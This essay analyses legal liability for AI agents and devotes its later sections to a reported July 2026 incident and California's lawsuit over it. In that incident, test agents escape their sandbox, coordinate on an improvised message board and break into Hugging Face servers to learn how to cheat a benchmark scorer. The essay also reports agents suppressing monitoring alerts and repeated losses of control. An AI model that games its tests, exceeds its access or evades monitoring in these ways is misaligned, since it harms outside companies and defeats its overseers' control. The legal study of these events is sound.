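Under strict products liability, the jury judges the product, so a developer can test an agent thoroughly and still be liable if the agent is defective. Courts may also exclude evidence of good practice. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a worker fell through a scaffold, and Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld a ruling that excluded evidence that the scaffold met industry and government standards. California's supreme court was more permissive in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), holding that industry custom can be relevant to whether a design reasonably balances risk and benefit.

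A US developer cannot know how far its precautions will reduce its liability until it knows whether the court will treat its agent as a product. Calo expects courts that regard AI as socially useful to avoid imposing strict liability on its makers.

### The EU's new rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, including all software except free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

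Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. These include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim did not use exclusively for work, and damage to data that the victim did not use for work at all. A patient harmed by a scheduling agent could claim, but PocketOS could not have. The claim is normally against the manufacturer, so a hospital that only deployed the agent would still face a negligence claim under national law.

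The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rebuttable presumptions help.

| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence; the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm; or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes |
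| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely |

These presumptions address much of Benhamou and Ferland's concern that a plaintiff cannot reconstruct how an AI system failed. They also give the developer a reason to keep good records, because it may need its logs and test results to rebut a presumption.

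Precautions reduce a developer's liability only indirectly. A developer might cite a recognised standard to show what level of safety people could expect, and under the directive an agent is not defective merely because a better one exists. But the developer remains liable for the whole loss even if a third party's mistake contributed to it, and cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes the injured person.

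The developer's main defence is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect (the state-of-the-art defence). The test is objective. The EU's highest court held in 1997, under the previous directive, that knowledge counts if it was accessible, even if the manufacturer did not have it. Under the new directive, the relevant period includes any time when the product was within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its agent therefore cannot rely on the state of knowledge at launch if researchers discovered the flaw a year later.

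Lawyers will argue about how to describe the defect, as they do about how to describe a foreseeable harm. The developer of the scheduling agent may say that nobody could have discovered a flaw affecting patients with one rare heart condition. The family will reply that everybody knew such agents sometimes misrank urgent cases. If courts accept the family's description, the defence will rarely succeed for AI agents.

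### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse's staff had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. US courts use the same reasoning, and many have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction.

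Ramakrishnan wants to extend this rule to negligence claims against AI developers. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could put the case to a jury without an expert witness or any further evidence of carelessness. He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first is that the model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. The second is that it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or other people.

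He thinks plaintiffs need this help because independent experts are scarce. Former employees of the frontier companies founded and run many of the organisations that test models, and some may still own shares in those companies. The testers also depend on developers for access, which gives them reason to avoid offending developers. Lior told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court could similarly infer fault without examining the car's data.

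The proposal is milder than the EU's rule, under which a court that finds an obvious malfunction must presume a defect unless the developer disproves it. Ramakrishnan's proposal would let jurors infer carelessness, but they could still believe the developer's evidence that it took reasonable care. Audits, tests and safeguards would therefore still matter at trial, although they would be less likely to end the case beforehand.

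The inference works better for outrageous behaviour than for ordinary mistakes. An agent that uses a stranger's password to empty a bank account satisfies the first definition, but a scheduling agent that ranks one heart patient too low has probably not malfunctioned in Ramakrishnan's sense, because nobody expects a human or artificial scheduler to be right every time.

A falling barrel suggests carelessness because careful people can keep barrels from falling. But nobody yet knows how to build a powerful agent that never misbehaves, so a malfunction is weaker evidence that its developer was careless. The proposal is therefore best justified on practical grounds. It is fair to ask the developer to explain what happened because it has the records and the expertise.

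### What insurers will cover

Insurance often determines whether the victim gets paid, though it doesn't change whether a company is liable, and US jurors usually don't hear about it. Most US businesses have a general liability policy, which covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property. The standard form has long excluded lost or corrupted electronic data. Such a policy would normally cover the warehouse fire but not a claim over a deleted database, for which a company needs cyber or professional liability insurance.

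Insurance may no longer cover a fire caused by a warehouse's AI agent. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from the technology, as well as harms such as defamation. If the warehouse's agent runs on a language model and its policy includes this exclusion, the warehouse may have to pay for the fire damage, however careful it was.

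The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it did not then plan to use its exclusions. Berkley's exclusion for some professional and directors' policies applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could exclude a claim in which an agent played only a minor part.

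Good precautions can help a company get cover from some specialist insurers, as well as defend a lawsuit. Armilla, which began selling AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and pays for certain losses if the model's performance later deteriorates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to audits against its own standard. Insurance is less help with punitive damages, which some states, including California and New York, do not allow it to pay.

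A company must also use the precautions it describes to its insurer. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A software company that tells its insurer that a person approves every deletion and then lets its engineers switch off the approval requests could lose its cover in the same way.

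## Whether looking for dangers increases liability

A developer that tests its agent can cite the tests as evidence of care, but the results may also show that it knew about the danger. Suppose the developer of the hospital's scheduling agent goes through these steps:

1. Before release, engineers run the agent on 10,000 simulated patient lists. On 40 of them, it ranks an urgent heart patient too low.
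2. An engineer describes the problem in a memo.
3. The team adds a check that cuts the errors to 10. Removing the rest would take six more months, so the developer releases the agent.
4. A heart patient whom the agent ranked too low dies. The family sues and gets the memo through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

The developer can no longer argue that such an error was unforeseeable. The memo also helps the family prove causation, because it identifies the flaw. It may even support punitive damages, because the developer knew about the remaining errors when it released the agent. If the developer had never run the test, the family would have had to work out what it would have shown.

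### Is it cheaper not to know?

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their products and disclosing what they find. The pattern is familiar from litigation over toxic substances, but he finds it more troubling in AI. Regulators can demand tests from makers of cars and chemicals, whereas the public relies heavily on AI developers to discover what their own models might do.

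Skipping a reasonable test is itself careless, and constructive knowledge includes what the test would have revealed, but the family must still prove what it would have revealed. The table uses invented figures to show why this burden of proof matters. It assumes that the family receives $5 million in compensation if it wins, and that the memo creates a 10% chance of another $20 million in punitive damages.

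| | No test | Test and partial fix |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that a family wins | 20% | 60% |
| Expected compensation | $4 million | $3 million |
| Expected punitive damages | $0 | $2 million |
| Cost of the test and fix | $0 | $100,000 |
| Developer's total | $4 million | $5.1 million |

Testing prevents three deaths but costs the developer an extra $1.1 million. If families won more than about 26% of their cases against a developer that had not tested, testing would be cheaper.

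Families suing over an AI agent have one advantage in proving what a missing test would have shown. If the developer has kept the version that made the mistake, a court could order the developer to let the family's expert run the test on it. The expert would need realistic patient lists and the agent's original settings. The developer would also object, with some reason, that an expert who knows how the patient died will choose a test that exposes that error.

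Early lawsuits over chatbots suggest that testing too little also carries legal risk. Ramakrishnan cites the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and the model had passed. Both sides evidently expect thorough testing to count in OpenAI's favour. But a developer can defend a passed test much more easily than a memo about a danger it only partly fixed.

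Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers took this view of the nuclear industry. That industry is a doubtful comparison, because regulators require nuclear operators to keep extensive records, while an AI developer can often avoid creating a damaging record.

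Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve the problem. Jurors would still award more against a company that knew of a danger, and evidence that a model caused harm would cost its developer even more, because the plaintiff would not also have to prove carelessness. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals use a published model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can log its use. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though that is more dangerous. Under negligence, however, publishing them without a good reason may itself be careless.

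### What a company can keep out of court

After the patient's death, the developer might require a doctor's approval before the agent moves anyone down the list. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops the family from using this change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, companies might hesitate to make such changes. A later change is also weak evidence of earlier carelessness. In 1869, the English judge Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

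The rule has several limits:

- The family can use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer denies this.
- The repair must come after the injury in the lawsuit. If the developer updates the agent after one death and a second patient dies anyway, the second family can tell the jury about the update.
- Many courts do not apply the rule to a company's investigation of an accident. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court let jurors see a manufacturer's report on why a logging machine had caught fire.
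- States have their own versions. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule does not apply to strict products liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would hardly leave a defect in place and invite more lawsuits.

The reasoning in *Ault* applies well to a developer with thousands of customers, since one unrepaired flaw could injure many people. It is less convincing about the decision to investigate, because a developer that has not found the flaw does not know how many lawsuits to expect.

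Legal privilege protects some documents from discovery. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that employees' communications with a company's lawyers can be privileged if the company needs them for legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The family could not read an engineer's confidential message to the developer's lawyers, but they could question the engineer under oath about how often the agent had failed its tests.

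A separate rule partly protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The rule seldom covers routine testing, and hiring a consultant through a law firm may not change that. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit.

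Some companies have asked courts to let them withhold candid reviews of their own safety from people who sue them. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee, and a federal appeals court held that no such privilege covered routine reviews before an accident. The court thought companies had enough reasons to carry out these reviews without the privilege.

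A developer that relies on privilege generally cannot show the jury the favourable parts of a privileged test while hiding the rest. If only the lawyers receive a full written account of a failure, the engineers may also not learn enough to fix it.

### Judging a precaution after the accident

Even a careful record may look bad after someone has died. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how knowing about an accident changes people's view of a precaution. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour presentation about a drawbridge in Duluth. A winter operator would cost the city $100,000 a year and prevent floods that each did $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire one if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

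Twenty-five students acted as planners before any flood, and 24% chose to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors after a flood in the bridge's first winter. They heard the same evidence, and 57% held the city liable for not hiring an operator. The judge warned roughly half of these jurors about hindsight and told them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

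Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that students deciding alone differ from a real jury. They also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the difference. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer could lose a lawsuit over a choice most people would have approved beforehand.

The experiment provides no evidence that the city would have done better without written warnings, because every participant saw a memo from the city's disaster commission that described the danger of flooding and recommended that the city consider an operator. To measure the effect of such a memo, researchers would have to show it to only some jurors.

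It is reasonable to revise an estimate of risk somewhat after an accident. *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for not systematically considering that an outcome may be evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose experts think it equally likely that the chemical warehouse's yearly chance of a fire is 0.5% or 5%. If a fire breaks out in the first year, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and the average estimate rises from 2.75% to about 4.6%. The jury can use this to judge which estimate was right, but it must still decide how the risk should have looked to a company that did not know there would be a fire.

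*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes a further problem called outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. A dated test report is one of the few things that could counter both biases. If honest tests of the warehouse had suggested a very low risk, jurors could compare their own impressions with a figure from before the fire. The report should count against the company if the tests had suggested a high risk and the company had done nothing.

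### Jurors and the price of a life

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for weighing costs against lives. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service several versions of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the versions below, the company could have prevented ten deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 a car, but chose not to. Each victim's family had already won $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

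The table also includes two versions from a follow-up with 206 people, which Viscusi describes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

| What the company did | Share who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the road safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
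| Ignored a staff engineer's analysis (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

At $3 million a life, the ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the $40 million repair. A company that followed the regulator's method and the Hand formula therefore received the harshest punishment. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a figure they had to exceed to get the company's attention.

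He thinks carmakers learned from such reactions. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over a fuel-tank fire, after seeing an internal memo that valued preventing such fires at about $2.40 a car. The plaintiffs said a safer tank position would have cost $8.59. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. When GM investigated its faulty ignition switches in 2014, its 315-page report mentioned no economic analysis of their safety. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect".

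The fuel-tank verdict is weak evidence that jurors punish sound analysis. Viscusi himself calculated that a proper value for life would have made the safer tank worth $77 a car, so GM's decision was wrong as well as coldly expressed. GM may also have had other reasons for avoiding frank discussion of the switches. Avoiding it did not save GM money, since the company paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case over the switches.

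*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticises a body of jury research, much of it funded by Exxon, that includes Viscusi's experiment. The simulated trials were very short, gave far more information favouring the plaintiff than the defendant, and left out arguments that a real defendant would make about damages. Actual punitive awards are uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and about 7% of those were in product liability cases. Judges can also reduce awards, and Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors about risk than potential jurors did.

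The experiment mainly concerns putting a price on lives, which is different from an AI developer's testing for dangers. Every company in it knew that its car might be dangerous and left the danger in place, whereas the developer of the scheduling agent removed three-quarters of the errors it found. That developer's best approach would be to tell jurors what its tests had led it to fix, since participants were least likely to want punitive damages when the company gave that kind of explanation. The improvement was modest, though, and 76% still wanted them.

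### Radiologists who overrule an AI

Experiments with hypothetical malpractice cases show how people react when someone disregards a specific warning. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented such cases to more than 1,300 people, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Bernstein said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had used no AI.

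In a follow-up described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who wrongly concluded that a patient's brain scan showed no bleeding, although an AI had flagged the scan as abnormal. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had looked twice.

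Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also reports that participants were more lenient if they knew how often the AI made mistakes. A company whose monitor constantly raises false alarms about its agent should therefore record the false alarm rate. Otherwise, jurors may not understand why someone ignored the one alarm that was correct.

These studies most closely match the situation of a deployer that overrides a warning about a particular action, such as a suspicious payment. They apply less to a developer that learns from testing that its agent will sometimes fail, because the radiologist had the patient's scan and could have looked at it again. According to AJMC (2026), the follow-up cannot predict the results of real trials. Still, the difference between 75% and 53% suggests that a company can reduce the blame for a wrong decision by showing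 that it took the warning seriously.

### Requiring companies to test and report

If the law requires a test, a company cannot avoid a damaging record by choosing not to test. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly impose such a requirement on the largest developers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
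| What they publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for new models | Largely the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so it breaks the law if it promises a test and skips it. But the developer chooses most of the tests, and can reduce its risk of breaking the law by promising few of them. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

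The incident deadlines could even make developers less willing to look for incidents, because they start only once a developer discovers or recognises one. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which makes it harder for a developer to hide that it skipped a test.

Both statutes focus on catastrophes and serious losses of control, which Ramakrishnan notes include some crimes that a model commits without human direction. The statutes probably would not cover the PocketOS deletion or the scheduling error. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own documents in a lawsuit.

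These laws, then, do little to change a developer's incentive to look for risks of ordinary accidents, but they do more for catastrophic risks if someone checks whether the published tests are any good. Without that check, a developer could satisfy much of the law with a long document and a few easy tests.

### Outside investigators and protected results

The independent checks that Ramakrishnan recommends would more directly address the incentive to avoid testing, because the law would let outsiders investigate without the developer's permission. Once an outsider reports a flaw, the developer knows about it and gains nothing from having skipped its own test. A legislature could keep the investigators' conclusions out of court, as US law does with NTSB accident reports, and plaintiffs would have to prove the facts in other ways.

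Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages if a developer wrongfully injures someone and either failed to disclose the incident or did not take reasonable steps to discover it. In the scheduling example, a similar rule that doubled compensation if the developer had not tested would raise the cost of not testing from $4 million to $8 million, compared with $5.1 million for testing. But the family must win its case before it can collect extra damages, so the rule would be weakest where nobody can prove what a test would have shown.

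Viscusi would instead protect the company's analysis. If a company used the government's method and the dollar value it assigns to a life, and found that a precaution cost more than it was worth, only the company could introduce the analysis at trial. The protection would not apply if the analysis showed that the precaution was worth its cost and the company still rejected it.

This would be risky for AI agents, though it might work for cars, where decades of crash data limit how far a company can skew its estimates. An AI developer could choose a low probability of failure, conclude that a safeguard was not worthwhile, and keep the calculation from the people who need it to prove foreseeability. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a better model. It protects certain analyses of medical errors that hospitals share with specialist safety organisations but leaves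 patients' medical records available to the court. An equivalent law for AI could protect engineers' candid discussion of a failure while letting the family see the test results and the agent's logs.

A legislature could also let the family use the test results to prove negligence but not to obtain punitive damages, provided the developer had fixed what it reasonably could and told its customers about the rest. In the scheduling example, this rule would reduce the cost of testing from $5.1 million to $3.1 million, less than the cost of not testing. The family could still recover full compensation. A hospital that knew about the remaining errors could have a doctor check every heart patient's place on the list.

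## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, OpenAI published a detailed report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 16 November, California sued the company over the attack, relying partly on what OpenAI had admitted. The agents were taking an internal test, and OpenAI was both their developer and deployer, so it cannot blame a customer for setting them up badly.

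### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released. The other was an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Copies of both worked as agents on a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym, inside a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities.

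From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a shared internal service with a flaw nobody knew about. They found other people's login credentials exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

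*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its own role only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The announcement came on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public a day later.

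OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

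The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce an answer to any problem without solving it, but their written reasoning showed that they mistakenly worried the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

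The difference between the two accounts has little effect on liability. In both, the agents were cheating to get a better score, a problem OpenAI says it has studied for a decade. The investigators agreed with OpenAI not to assess how effective its safeguards were, so neither side can cite their work as a finding on whether the company took reasonable care.

### Warnings before the attack

By OpenAI's own account, its staff noticed trouble three times before the attack began.

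| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents getting onto the internet without permission | It describes no response |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used |

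OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day through a different flaw. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, deliberately removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. He also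 alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it disabled safeguards and missed some signals, but not that it lacked proper oversight or misled anyone.

Bonta adds that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Incidents that OpenAI knew about before July help to show that the attack was foreseeable. Those that happened later, or that OpenAI discovered only later, show at most that the danger continues. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.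 That admission also shows at most that the danger continues.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from them, and make restitution of money it obtained improperly. Restitution would not normally cover Hugging Face's repair costs, because OpenAI never received that money.

California also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But judges can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 a violation, over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI could therefore owe more in penalties for its public assurances than for the attack.

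### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta repeated his accusations on 22 November, writing that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

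Pusateri's point has support. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported that its agents also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. But the point is risky for OpenAI in court. If every major developer had seen agents escape before July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can be careless. The point would help OpenAI more if it could show that other developers used similar containment and had good reasons for it.

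### Foreseeability in the state's two claims

California's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. None of its claims is for negligence. A practice can be fraudulent under this law even if nobody intended to deceive. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), California's supreme court asked only whether members of the public were likely to be deceived. If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests and did not provide it, the state could win this part of the case without proving that anyone could have foreseen the attack.

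Foreseeability matters more to whether the practice was unfair. Under one common test, which is similar to the Hand formula, the judge weighs the conduct's usefulness against the gravity of the harm. What OpenAI knew may also affect the size of the penalty, since judges consider how wilful a violation was.

The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that a community or many people share. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI could answer that its agents attacked a few particular companies and that a risk to the rest of the public is too vague to be a nuisance.

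When a nuisance claim rests on carelessness, foreseeability matters in much the same way as it does in negligence. In *Melton v. Boustred* (2010), a man advertised a party at his house on MySpace, and strangers attacked some of the guests. A California appeals court held that he owed the guests no duty of care, so their nuisance claim failed along with their negligence claim. The state can avoid this problem if it proves that OpenAI knew of the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

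An order to abate a nuisance deals with a danger that still exists, so OpenAI's later improvements matter more here than they would in a negligence case. The company says it has removed the shared service from its research sandboxes, is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation, and is using its own models to look for weaknesses. The judge may see little left to abate if these measures work, but the state's case for an order becomes much stronger if agents have escaped since.

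### What the case can settle

The case might establish disputed facts, such as who at OpenAI knew about the message board and when. If a court decided such a fact after a full trial, Hugging Face might be able to stop OpenAI from contesting it again in a later lawsuit. A settlement without admissions would not give Hugging Face that advantage.

The court cannot decide in this case what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, or how much of the blame belongs to anyone else. The case is also unlikely to show how jurors view reasonable care in AI testing, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in such actions under the Unfair Competition Law. Even a clear judgment from the San Francisco trial court would not bind other courts.

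### Two other lawsuits

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack. It relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system without permission or causes such access. It also cites AB 316, the statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, and describes OpenAI as both developer and deployer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

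AB 316 does not remove the need to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit alleges the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI could reply that it did not learn until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, that its agents had been inside Hugging Face.

Florida's lawsuit of 1 June does plead negligence, but it is about ChatGPT and was filed before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames OpenAI's "careless introduction" of the chatbot for suicides, shootings and harm to children, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The lawsuit may produce a ruling on how much care a developer owes the public, but not on how to contain an agent during a test.

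### If Hugging Face sued for negligence

If Hugging Face brought its own negligence claim in California, it should have little difficulty showing foreseeability at the duty stage, because the state's courts consider broad categories of conduct and harm. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist died after hitting the truck. California's supreme court asked whether stopping there could foreseeably lead to a collision, and left the details to the jury. Likewise, a company that tests agents' hacking skills can foresee that an escaped agent might hack someone.

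On proximate cause, OpenAI would describe the harm in detail, as supposedly isolated agents organising themselves, finding a new flaw and attacking another company to deceive a scorer. OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and the first known case of its kind. Hugging Face would describe it as unauthorised access to an outside company's computers. A court that considered only the general kind of harm would probably accept Hugging Face's description.

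Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials before the attack. One agent used a credential on 13 May while looking for a file, and others used six more on 26 May. OpenAI has not said whether anyone noticed at the time. If its logs recorded the credential use, a jury could find that a reasonable investigation in June would have uncovered it.

### The decision to restart

Hugging Face's best argument is that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after it learned that agents in the same kind of test had broken into its own systems. The people in charge did not yet understand what had happened. OpenAI's staff had also known about the message board since at least 27 June, and their knowledge would normally count as the company's.

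OpenAI's best answer is that after the first escape it closed the route the agents had used, removed the credential they shared from new tests and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The second escape used a separate flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI would also argue that testing dangerous abilities before release is itself a precaution, and that the public would be less safe if developers stopped.

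This would be a good defence for most software companies, but it is weaker here because OpenAI was testing whether the models could find and exploit security flaws. A sandbox is poorly suited to that test if it is secure only when the software around it has no undiscovered flaws. The value of the research justifies running it somewhere, but does not explain why the agents needed even an indirect path to the internet.

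Hugging Face would still have to prove causation. A short pause might only have delayed the attack, because the engineers did not know about the second flaw and might not have found it. Hugging Face would therefore do better to argue that OpenAI should have removed the shared service from the tests, as it did after 20 July.

### What the four precautions would have had to do

| Precaution | What might have protected Hugging Face | OpenAI's likely answer |
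|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agents | Closing every indirect route to the internet, or adding a second barrier that did not depend on the first | Some research tasks needed software from outside |
| Independent audit | Testing the sandbox and the services connected to it, and testing them again after the repairs of 5 July | An auditor might also have missed an unknown flaw |
| Testing in stages | Starting with a few agents, short runs and problems known to be solvable | A small test might not have revealed how agents behave in large groups |
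| Shutdown | Stopping on 27 June or 5 July until staff understood the message board | Staff had contained the problem they knew about |

OpenAI's data gives some support to the argument for testing in stages. About 22% of the problems (198 of 898) had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Yet they made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. A first stage with solvable problems and shorter runs would probably have been safer, though it would have measured less of what the models could do.

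OpenAI could stop the tests once it decided to, so a faster off switch would have made little difference. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and the crucial alert came on 19 July, so nearly all the delay was in noticing the attack. OpenAI also found and shut down one more version of the experimental model on 29 July, six days after it had reported shutting down the whole family, which suggests that its list of what was running was incomplete.

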